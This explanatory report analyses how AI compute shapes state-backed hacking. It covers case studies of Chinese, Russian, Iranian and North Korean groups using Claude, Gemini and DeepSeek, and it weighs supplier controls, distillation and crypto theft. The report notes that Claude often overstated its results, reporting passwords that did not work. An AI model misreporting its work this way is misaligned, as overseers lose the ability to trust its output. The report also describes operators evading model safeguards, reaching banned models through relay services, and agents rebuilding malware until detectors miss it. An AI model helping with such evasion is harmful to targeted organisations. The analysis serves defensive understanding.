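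Vapor Panda may not have paid DeepSeek at all. CrowdStrike thinks the group may have cut its costs by running models on its own servers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. To run V4.1 Flash, it would have needed enough memory as well as enough speed. The model takes up 552 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding it requires at least seven chips. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would have been enough for both the memory and the computation.

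### What the estimate leaves out

The total for 200 targets is an upper bound on the planning agents' input only if the reported intrusion used at least as much input as the average target. It probably did, since many targets saw only brief attempts. But in Check Point's certificate case, the agents used 3.6 billion tokens per target, and at that rate Vapor Panda's campaign would have needed 30 chips. The total also excludes the worker agents, whose use CrowdStrike did not estimate. Even if the true figure were a hundred times that total, the campaign would have occupied 1,200 chips, less than a thousandth of China's stock.

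Failed runs can greatly increase the compute used per success. The certificate thief obtained more than 300 certificates, but only three were usable. Another operator gave 292 objectives connected with stealing cryptocurrency to ARTEX. The agents used 167.5 million tokens, found serious weaknesses and sometimes reported that they had moved the money, but the operator's wallet stayed empty. Token counts measure how much work the agents did, but they are a poor guide to whether it succeeded.

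An attack's compute also excludes training, because DeepSeek paid to train V4.1 Flash and anyone can download it. An attacker would need chips for training only if it wanted a model that nobody has published.

The agents also depended on material they could not have produced with more inference. In an attack on a Greek government body, Vapor Panda's operator supplied login keys from a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory, and the keys apparently still worked. Someone had to steal or buy that copy first. Counting only the tokens used in an attack leaves out years of earlier espionage.

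The most important omission is the search for unknown flaws. In the Check Point cases, the agents often relied on weaknesses that experts have understood for years, such as poor passwords and files left open to the internet, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). Finding a new flaw in widely used and carefully reviewed software may require a model to examine millions of lines of code many times. The Vapor Panda figures can't be used to estimate how much compute that takes.

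### The formula with numbers

By the earlier formula, defenders are safe if D × d > k × A × a, where D is the American share of the world's AI compute (about 72%) and A is China's (about 10%).

Suppose that China used 5% of its compute for attack (a = 0.05) and the United States used 0.5% for defence (d = 0.005). Neither figure is an estimate, since nobody appears to have published one for either country. With k at 1, so that a unit of compute is worth as much in defence as in attack, the two sides would be

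defence: 72 × 0.005 = 0.36

attack: 1 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

These are percentages of the world's compute. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, they come to 72,000 for defence and 100,000 for attack. China would have the advantage despite owning about a seventh as much compute.

The sides break even when 72 × d = k × 10 × a, which gives

a / d = 7.2 / k

When k is 1, the limit on China's fraction is roughly seven times the American one, the margin already described. If defence takes twice as much compute as attack (k = 2), the limit falls to 3.6 times. Once k reaches 7.2, the American lead is gone, and China needs only to match the American fraction. If defence takes half as much compute as attack (k = 0.5), the limit rises to 14.4 times. Uncertainty about smuggling matters less than the value of k. If China has 14% of the world's compute, the top of the range given earlier, the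 limit at k = 1 would be about 5 times instead of 7.2.

For ordinary intrusions, an attacker runs short of people and access long before it runs short of chips, so these numbers are not a forecast of how many networks China can break into. At 12 chips each, 100,000 H100-equivalents could run more than 8,000 campaigns of Vapor Panda's size at once, but China is unlikely to have enough skilled operators free, or enough useful stolen passwords, for that many. Taking away nine-tenths of its compute would make little difference to these intrusions. The formula is more informative about work that can absorb almost any amount of compute, of which the search for unknown flaws is the most likely example.

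### Why defenders' compute is hard to mobilise

Some of the chips in the American total may not be running yet. The world total of 20 million counts chips sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A six-month delay would reduce that to about 12 million. The same lag presumably affects China, so it changes the amounts more than the ratio between the two countries.

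Most of the rest is already in use. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. In May 2026 Epoch AI described supply as tight and estimated that rental prices had risen about 30% that year. An owner who moves chips to defence therefore has to turn away customers or delay a product.

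Judging by one large deal, the 72,000 H100-equivalents in the example above would cost up to $3.6 billion a year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. Raising the American fraction from 0.5% to the 0.7% needed to break even would increase the cost to about $5 billion a year. A government could afford this, but a company has little reason to spend billions on protecting strangers.

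Ownership of AI compute is also scattered. The five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest probably belongs to smaller developers, businesses that run open-weight models, and users of AI for images, biology or robotics. No one can direct all of this compute to an emergency. A hostile government has an easier task, because a few companies could supply all the chips it needs.

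The organisations under attack often don't own the chips. A Latin American foreign ministry owns none of the 72% that the formula counts on its side, and benefits only if it buys protection or if an American company or government decides to help. The formula adds up the compute of everyone who might defend, but an intruder faces only the compute actually used to defend the target.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix, and that can take years. In the Greek case, the exposed keys had apparently still not been changed four years later, even though changing them needed no AI. Attackers work much faster. After one recent disclosure, the Chinese groups Vault Panda and Genesis Panda were attacking within 24 hours, and CrowdStrike investigated more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in the first four days, according to SiliconANGLE.

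AI can make this worse in the short run. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports that CrowdStrike's researchers think advanced models are probably adding to the number of disclosed flaws while the time to repair them shrinks. A simple correction to the formula multiplies the defenders' side by the share of fixes that people install before an attack arrives. If that share is one half, the 0.36 in the example becomes 0.18, and the break-even ratio falls from 7.2/k to 3.6/k.

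### What defenders can do with the same tools

Defenders have advantages that a comparison of chips leaves out. Much of the world runs the same software, so one search can help everyone who uses it. OpenAI recently used an autonomous system to find 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on a large share of the world's servers, and used the results to prepare fixes. Linux developers can repair each flaw once for all users, while rival attackers who keep their discoveries secret each have to run their own search. For shared code, this should lower k, perhaps to well below 1.

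A defender also has its own source code, a list of its machines and records of who has logged in, while an intruder has to discover most of this from outside. ARTEX is also noisy, generating hundreds of log entries through trial and error and leaving its own name in files and accounts. Kaspersky's researchers concluded that AI does not yet make attacks fundamentally harder to detect, because the activity on the victim's machine is familiar. Meyers told Korean reporters that organisations can still stop these attacks if they watch their networks around the clock.

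A shared search does little about weak passwords, forgotten servers and badly configured accounts, which ARTEX's users mostly exploited. These weaknesses differ between organisations, so each organisation needs its own examination, but defenders could have enough compute for that. If they probed each of a million organisations for 16 H100-hours, as much compute as Vapor Panda's planning agents used on one target, the 72,000 H100-equivalents in the example could finish in about nine days and then start again.

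Defenders would use 5,000 times as much compute as an attacker who probes 200 targets, so k in the formula would be 5,000. They could still supply that much, because 5,000 times a dozen chips is about 60,000 chips. A high k is therefore manageable when the attack uses very little compute, but it becomes dangerous when the attacker can use a lot of compute and still benefit from it.

The work around the scan is harder than the scan itself. Unlike an attacker, a defender needs permission from each of the million owners, and careless testing can interrupt a hospital's or a bank's work. Someone then has to decide which findings are real, since Check Point's cases show that agents can be wrong even about whether they have stolen any money. Each organisation also needs staff who can change the passwords, replace the old server and check that nothing important has stopped working.

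## The models Chinese state hackers use

Defenders can keep capable models from attackers only when the attackers depend on a supplier willing to refuse them. Chinese state-backed groups have used American models, whose suppliers can monitor them and close their accounts. But several groups now use DeepSeek and other Chinese models, which they can run on chips that no American company controls. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so banning these groups from American models can delay their access to new capabilities but can't remove the ones they already have.

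### What the supplier of a model can do

A company that hosts a model can warn the organisations under attack, as well as refuse requests and close accounts. It doesn't need more compute than the attacker to do this, because the attacker is using the company's compute. The company can also learn of an attacker's plans from the requests before the attack reaches its target.

The supplier has to recognise an attack before it can respond, which is difficult because professional security testers make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons. It also sees only the activity on its own service. A ban does little to stop someone who can open a new account or buy access through a reseller.

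### Anthropic's GTG-1002 case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a Chinese attacker who had used the company's Claude models at nearly every stage of an operation. In mid-September Anthropic detected a larger campaign by a group it named GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

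Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group worked. The group's operators chose the targets and evaded Claude's safeguards. They used Claude Code, a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Several copies of Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The group's own software divided up the work and kept track of it between sessions. Most of the other tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing.

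Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples, compared with the 10% to 20% human share that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Anthropic does not explain what its percentages measure.

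Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers doubted the claim of autonomy. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* describes critics who thought Anthropic had played down the human role, perhaps for marketing. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the attackers had invented nothing new. Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other companies could have used to check its account.

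Some of Anthropic's own findings support the sceptics. Claude often overstated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. The campaign is good evidence that a state-backed group used a model for much of the work of an intrusion, but weaker evidence that the model could have done that work without skilled people.

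Anthropic's ability to respond once it noticed the attacks matters more for supplier control than how autonomous they were. Over ten days it closed accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. No one could have done the same if the group had run a model on its own servers. But the response came after some of the break-ins, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had already passed its access to victims' networks to other teams. An intruder with a working password can stay in a network even after losing access to the model.

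### Chinese users of Gemini and Claude in 2026

Google has a similar view of the people who misuse its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for February covers the last quarter of 2025 and names four China-based groups:

- APT31 used Gemini to analyse flaws and plan tests against particular American targets.
- UNC795 used it several days a week to fix code and do research, and tried to build an AI tool for auditing software.
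- APT41 used it to develop malicious tools, translate code and learn how open-source programs work.
- Temp.HEX compiled information on individuals, including people in Pakistan, and soon afterwards included similar people in a campaign.

Google disabled the accounts and other assets of all four, and Gemini's safeguards blocked UNC795's attempts to create prohibited tools. Google had not yet seen any state group gain a capability that fundamentally changed the threat.

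The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more ambitious uses. UNC2814, one of Google's examples of Chinese and North Korean interest in finding flaws with AI, used Gemini to study router software. The China-linked group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages a relay network for hiding where attacks come from. A third attacker, suspected to be Chinese, used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google doesn't say which model powered those agents, so this attack may have been outside any American supplier's control.

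Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, who used Claude against about fifty organisations. At least two were undergraduates, and one member of the group was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The group had Claude search network and security products around the clock for zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker. Agents examined the code, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products in a laboratory. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

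This kind of work can use large amounts of compute, and the operators did it on other people's chips. The formula counts those chips as the defenders', but the attacker used them until Anthropic closed the accounts. A country's own stock of chips therefore understates the compute its hackers can use while their misuse goes unnoticed.

The link to the Chinese state is weaker than in the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the group's automated collection of public documents matched state intelligence priorities, but it names no government sponsor. It also reports that all the victims of the group's hands-on break-ins were inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation.

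Chinese attackers have used American models despite bans. Anthropic prohibits Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude, but in October 2026 the security company TrendAI reported that a suspected Chinese attacker had used Claude Code inside a victim's network, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The attacker reached the model through outside relay services. Attackers can also run models inside a victim's cloud account, where the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

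### Operations that used DeepSeek

In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found a server in Hong Kong where attackers had left more than 2,400 files open to the public. The files included stolen source code, exploit scripts, copied login pages and logs from two AI tools. According to *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), Claude Code ran the commands and kept the sessions going, while DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning and wrote the scripts.

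The attackers had broken into an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints, a Thai government system that held employees' national identity numbers, and two Taiwanese companies. They had scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries and prepared copies of two American local government websites, but Hunt.io found no confirmed break-in in the United States. The servers, the choice of targets and the language of the notes all pointed to China, though Hunt.io did not name a group or establish that the state was involved.

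The case may not have been a failure of Anthropic's controls, even though it involved Claude Code. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, and people can connect it to other developers' models. If DeepSeek's model did all the reasoning, Anthropic may have received few or none of the requests and had little to block.

Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a second, separate campaign against targets in Taiwan and Indonesia. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed DeepSeek through a messaging app. DeepSeek's agent looked for targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from attacks the attacker carried out by hand. Neither case is known to involve the Chinese state. Vapor Panda, the China-linked group that used DeepSeek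 in October, is a better example of state espionage.

In other cases, investigators could not identify the model the attackers used. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes one such case, a July attack on Taiwan's government that the Israeli company Dream investigated. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an AI agent had broken into government systems, but did not say who was responsible.

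TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks Chinese groups, made the broadest claim about state hackers when it said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* carries the findings, which Bloomberg first reported in August 2026. TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs showing that the groups used DeepSeek throughout their operations. A group called Grimfengxi used it to write exploit code, and Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third group, Huapi, used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.

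The scripts and logs are good evidence that these groups use AI. The claim of a doubling is harder to assess, because it comes from one firm that sells protection against such attacks, and the published account gives neither the number of attacks nor the period. More attacks also need not mean more successful ones, and the groups could have grown for other reasons. According to Lee, Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. These figures can't be used to test TeamT5's claim, because they stop before 2026 and don't separate out attempts made with AI.

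### Why they choose Chinese models

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He thinks they also want Western models, but that those have stricter safeguards that take much more effort to evade. One group, Slime22, got past them and used Claude Code to move through the systems of a Taiwanese technology company.

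Price is another reason. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, an intrusion by Vapor Panda's planning agents would have cost at most about $210. Hackers can also customise an open-weight model by training it on their own material, including stolen data they would not want to send to a foreign company.

Outsiders also cannot see how hackers use an open-weight model on a private server. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers do not publish reports on the criminal use of their models, and Lee argues that this makes attacks that use these models harder to trace and stop. Even if DeepSeek did watch for misuse, it would have little reason to act against its own government's hackers and could not switch off a copy they had downloaded.

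A state group can be sure that no American company sees its requests only if it runs the model itself instead of using a Chinese company's online service. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, was analysing camera footage of a single person. Another was working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry and exposed live passwords for a government database. DeepSeek had picked out requests that came through Claude Code and similar programs, the combination that Hunt.io found, although Anthropic measured the forwarding in July, a month later.

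As more groups run their own models, the public record will become less representative. Most known cases were either reported by American suppliers, which can see only their own customers, or found because attackers left a server open. Careful groups with their own models appear in neither. Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort told Infosecurity Magazine that analysts should separate what they observe in an operation from what they assume about the Chinese state's capabilities.

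### What the Kimi K3 case suggests about compute

TeamT5 had recorded no attacks that used Kimi K3, Moonshot's strongest model, although it considers K3 more powerful than DeepSeek's models. Its researchers believe K3 is too expensive for hackers to run.

A rough calculation shows how price could matter even to a state. Suppose a stronger model cost twenty times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash; this factor is an illustration, not K3's actual price. The upper estimate for one intrusion would rise from $210 to $4,200, which an intelligence service could easily afford. For 200 targets it would rise from $42,000 to $840,000, and a group that attacks hundreds of organisations every month would soon notice the difference.

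If TeamT5 is right, the majority's lead in compute has some effect on ordinary attacks, because scarce chips make strong models more expensive and hackers choose weaker ones instead. But the hackers did not say that cost was their reason, and they may have seen no need to replace a model that worked. TeamT5 also could not always identify the model used in an attack, so it may have missed some uses of K3.

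### How far open models lag behind

Hackers who give up American models lose some capability. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

How much a lag costs depends on the pace of progress. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every T months, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks that are

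2^(−L/T)

times as long as those of the leading model. With a doubling time of four months, chosen for illustration, a lag of four months leaves the open model with half the task length, and a lag of seven months leaves it with about 30%.

The gap may be wider for hackers than these estimates suggest. Both compare the best open model with the best closed one, but if TeamT5 is right, Chinese groups avoid the best open model because of its price. Developers also withhold some of their strongest models from the general public, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, so defenders with permission to use them may have a larger lead than a comparison of public models would show.

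The gap could also be narrower. Agent frameworks can make up for some of a model's weakness, and Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experiment with an add-on that supplied a model with more than 85,000 past cases of software flaws. Chinese developers may also have strong unreleased models, which estimates of the open-model lag do not cover. Infosecurity Magazine reports that several Chinese security companies, including 360 Security Technology, claim to have built systems that match the leading American ones at finding flaws. Nobody outside the companies appears to have tested those claims.

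Whether open models' lag behind the leading model protects anyone depends on the attack. None of the operations in Anthropic's September report relied on a technique that defenders had never seen. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, and last year's model may be good enough for those. Open models also keep improving even if their distance from the leader stays the same, so they can exploit more ordinary weaknesses over time.

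The lag matters more in the search for unknown flaws. If a closed model can find a flaw that open models will miss for another four to seven months, defenders have roughly that long to find it, write a fix and persuade people to install it. Four months is enough for a cloud company that updates its own servers, but it does little for organisations like the Greek government body that apparently left exposed keys unchanged for four years.

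### How distillation could shorten the lag

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model keeps the gains even if the developer later loses access to the stronger one. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. The developer still needs compute for training, but it avoids much of the work of discovering good solutions.

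Distillation is common and often legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google sells tools to do this. But most American developers forbid customers from distilling their models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had sent millions of queries to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns. It gave enough figures for five of them to estimate daily rates.

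| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Zhipu used many of its requests to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research systems. The figures come only from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. Still, they show how hard it is to keep a determined customer out. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic soon moved to another group.

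Anthropic found that a model distilled from a stronger one can gain dangerous cyber abilities even if the exchanges it learns from contain little about hacking, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. If the developer publishes the new model, state hackers can download it without dealing with Anthropic.

No one has published a reliable estimate of how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. They also do original research, and would have made some of their gains without distillation. Estimates of the lag already include the effect of past distillation, so the same amount in future would not necessarily reduce the lag. Better protection against distillation could increase it.

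There is some evidence that protection can work. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that Google had identified a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning and had recognised the attempt in real time. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, but gave up because the model's safeguards had degraded what it obtained. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. One company's precautions are therefore of limited use, because a developer can distil whichever strong model has the weakest protection.

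### How much supplier control still protects

*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper about the consequences for Africa, makes the most forceful case that suppliers remain powerful. It argues that a few actors in a single country hold and ration the decisive tool of cyber operations. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on its newest models, Fable and Mythos.

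That record is encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and attackers had less time to find ways around the newest models. The paper's claim is also too strong for China, which has both the models and the chips that Africa may lack. The groups that TeamT5 and CrowdStrike observed did useful work with models that no American company rations.

Supplier control delays attackers' access to any particular capability by only months, because once an open-weight model has it, no one can withdraw the copies. But the delay begins again with each new closed model, so defenders can keep a lead of several months as long as American developers stay ahead and protect their models from distillation.

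The formula can include this lead. Let q be the value of a unit of the attacker's compute relative to what it would be worth with the newest model. The defenders are then safe if

D × d > k × q × A × a

If the older model makes the attacker's compute half as useful, q is 0.5. With k at 1, China would have to devote about 14 times as large a fraction of its compute to attack as the United States devotes to defence, instead of about seven times. The value of q is close to zero for a search that only the newest model can carry out, so extra chips are of little use to the attacker there. It is close to 1 for attacks on weak passwords and unpatched servers, which older models handle well enough.

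The benefit also depends on defenders having the newest models. If developers restrict a model so tightly that hospitals, small companies and foreign ministries cannot use it, most defenders will have models much like the attacker's. Supplier control then protects them only if someone with access to the stronger model finds the flaws in their systems and helps fix them before an open model catches up.

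## Russia, Iran and North Korea: attackers with little compute of their own

Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers use AI to help them break into foreign governments and companies, although their countries, unlike China, have few AI chips and no models near the frontier. On Barak's reasoning, the three countries should therefore be easier to contain than China. But ordinary intrusions need very few chips, and a government can keep its hackers out of reach of foreign police however little compute it owns.

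### How little compute they have

By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. The other 18% is spread across the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so Russia, Iran and North Korea together must have far less than 18%.

Trade records give a better sense of scale for Russia. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August for about $300 million. Servers of that model hold eight AI chips each, so the shipments may have contained about 8,900 chips of the H100's class, or roughly 0.04% of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. One supplier's sales over five months don't show how many chips Russia has in all, but even ten times as many would be less than half a percent of the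 world total.

By the earlier estimate, a dozen H100s could have done the countable part of Vapor Panda's 11-day campaign against 200 organisations. The chips in the Indian shipments alone could run about 740 campaigns of that size at once. Iran and North Korea probably have less compute than Russia, but a hundredth as many chips would still be enough for seven. Having few chips seriously limits an attacker only in work that needs more compute, such as searching for unknown flaws.

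Russia's best-known language models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex. The Iranian company Part built its Dorna model on Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. North Korea is not known to have released a comparable model. Hackers from all three countries have used American models instead, which suggests they find those more useful than anything available at home.

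### Sanctions and the ways around them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and has banned most trade with Iran for decades. A 2017 UN Security Council resolution forbids member states to sell North Korea machinery and electrical equipment, including computers. These rules raise prices and limit quantities, but the Indian shipments show that a reseller in a third country can get around them.

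Sanctioned buyers also need a way to pay. Crypto Valley Journal's *Crypto crime explodes* describes A7A5, a rouble-backed digital token that processed more than $93 billion in transactions within a year of its launch in Kyrgyzstan. The United States sanctioned it in August 2025, and the EU banned transactions in it that November. Iranian proxy networks moved more than $2 billion through cryptocurrency wallets that investigators have confirmed. Most of this money presumably pays for ordinary trade, and these figures don't show that anyone used it to buy chips. But a payment as large as the $300 million for the Indian servers would be only about 0.3% of A7A5's volume.

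Attackers who rent chips don't need to import any. American sanctions already forbid most dealings with North Korea and Iran, but a cloud company can refuse a North Korean customer only if it recognises one. North Koreans routinely get jobs at American companies under false names. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips is unlikely to help, because its threshold of about 750 H100s is roughly sixty times what Vapor Panda's campaign needed.

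China is short of chips itself, so it is a better source of software than of hardware for Russia, Iran and North Korea. Their hackers can use DeepSeek's models. Two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, already run ARTEX, the agent framework used in Vapor Panda's campaign, according to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026).

### The Russian operation GTG-20006

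Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the most detailed public account of a Russian group's use of AI. The company calls the group GTG-20006 and considers it consistent with Midnight Blizzard, an espionage group that the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Reuters, in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

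Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or planned to attack. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe but also in the Middle East and Asia. The group also scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

The group repeatedly sought drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days taking the kit apart, which revealed the system's design, parts list and suppliers, and details of a product the company had not yet announced.

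Other operations targeted individuals. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' connections to offer them malware for their computers and phones. It combined what it stole from those devices with the hotels' guest records to identify people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. It also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian without alerting the owners. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also used flaws in camera-streaming services to access live video.

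The largest theft of personal data, from a North African government's technology authority, had no obvious connection to the war. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. In a separate campaign against cloud email, it obtained messages from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

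GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its most important innovation was automating how it evaded detection. Security companies normally study a piece of malware and then distribute a signature, a pattern that lets their products recognise and block it. The attacker then has to write something new, which takes time and skilled labour. The group had AI agents monitor whether security products recognised its tools. When a product detected a tool, the agents changed and rebuilt the tool until the product no longer detected it, then put it back into use. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

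This raises k, the compute that defence needs relative to attack, wherever defenders rely on signatures. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now replace their tools faster than defenders can write new detections. The report gives no figures for how quickly the agents worked or how often they succeeded. Defenders can also watch for behaviour that a rebuilt tool doesn't change, such as someone copying an entire mailbox or registering an unfamiliar device.

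The evidence is somewhat better than in the GTG-1002 case, for which Anthropic published nothing that outsiders could check. This time Anthropic names the malware, and Microsoft had independently described the hotel technique in July, but most of the account still relies on Anthropic's word.

Russia's share of the world's chips did not affect the operation, because the group ran its agents on Anthropic's chips. This also meant that Anthropic could disrupt the operation. It would lose that ability if the group switched to an open-weight model, and a somewhat weaker model might be good enough, since rewriting known tools is fairly routine programming.

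### Iranian and North Korean uses of AI

Google's February 2026 report on the misuse of Gemini describes how APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, used the model to find official email addresses and research people's business contacts. The group also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or pretext that would get the person to respond, and it used the model for translation. Google disabled the accounts. None of this takes much compute, since a profile and a few persuasive emails come to thousands of tokens, but Gemini helps Iranian operators write convincingly in languages they don't speak well.

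North Korean groups use AI more widely. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) places eight groups on a four-stage scale and rates their overall adoption as high. Three of them use AI throughout their workflow, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). One of the three, Jade Sleet (better known as TraderTraitor), specialises in stealing cryptocurrency. Between 8 and 12 June it posed as a recruiter for an invented blockchain company, then did the same with two more front companies, each with its own websites and social media profiles. Microsoft attributes the speed to generative AI. Microsoft also found more than 100 decoy documents by Onyx Sleet, which had produced dozens at a time within minutes.

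Jade Sleet seems to have changed quickly. In March, Greg Schlomer said on a podcast (Microsoft, 2026) that it was one of the more bureaucratic groups, which probably lacked the freedom to start experimenting with AI at once. By October it was in the top category of a formal scale. The two judgements are not strictly comparable, because Schlomer was giving an impression. Microsoft stresses that people still direct all of these operations.

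AI may help North Korea most by making its weaker hackers more productive. The security company Expel described a group it calls HexagonalRodent, which sent programmers fake job offers with infected coding tests. In the first three months of 2026, the group collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 computers. The wallets held up to $12 million, though Expel could not confirm how much the group withdrew. The group used ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI programming tool, and left the prompts for its malware exposed. Expel researcher Marcus Hutchins told *Wired*, according to Infobae, that North Korea sends many IT workers abroad but few are highly skilled. He said AI lets the less skilled ones run effective campaigns.

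### Cryptocurrency theft as state revenue

North Korean hackers stole about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in Dawn's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025* (2025). They stole an estimated $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, and one theft accounts for the whole increase over 2025.

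| Period or theft | Amount stolen | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, to early December | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to June 2026 | $643 million | TRM Labs |
| Binance, 29 October 2026 | $6.36 billion | TRM Labs |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |
| Since 2017 | $12.8 billion | TRM Labs |

TRM's figure for the first half of 2026, reported in CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026), was well below the $1.7 billion for the same months in 2025. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that defences were improving, because revenue from theft depends so heavily on a few large thefts that a half-year total is a poor guide to the trend.

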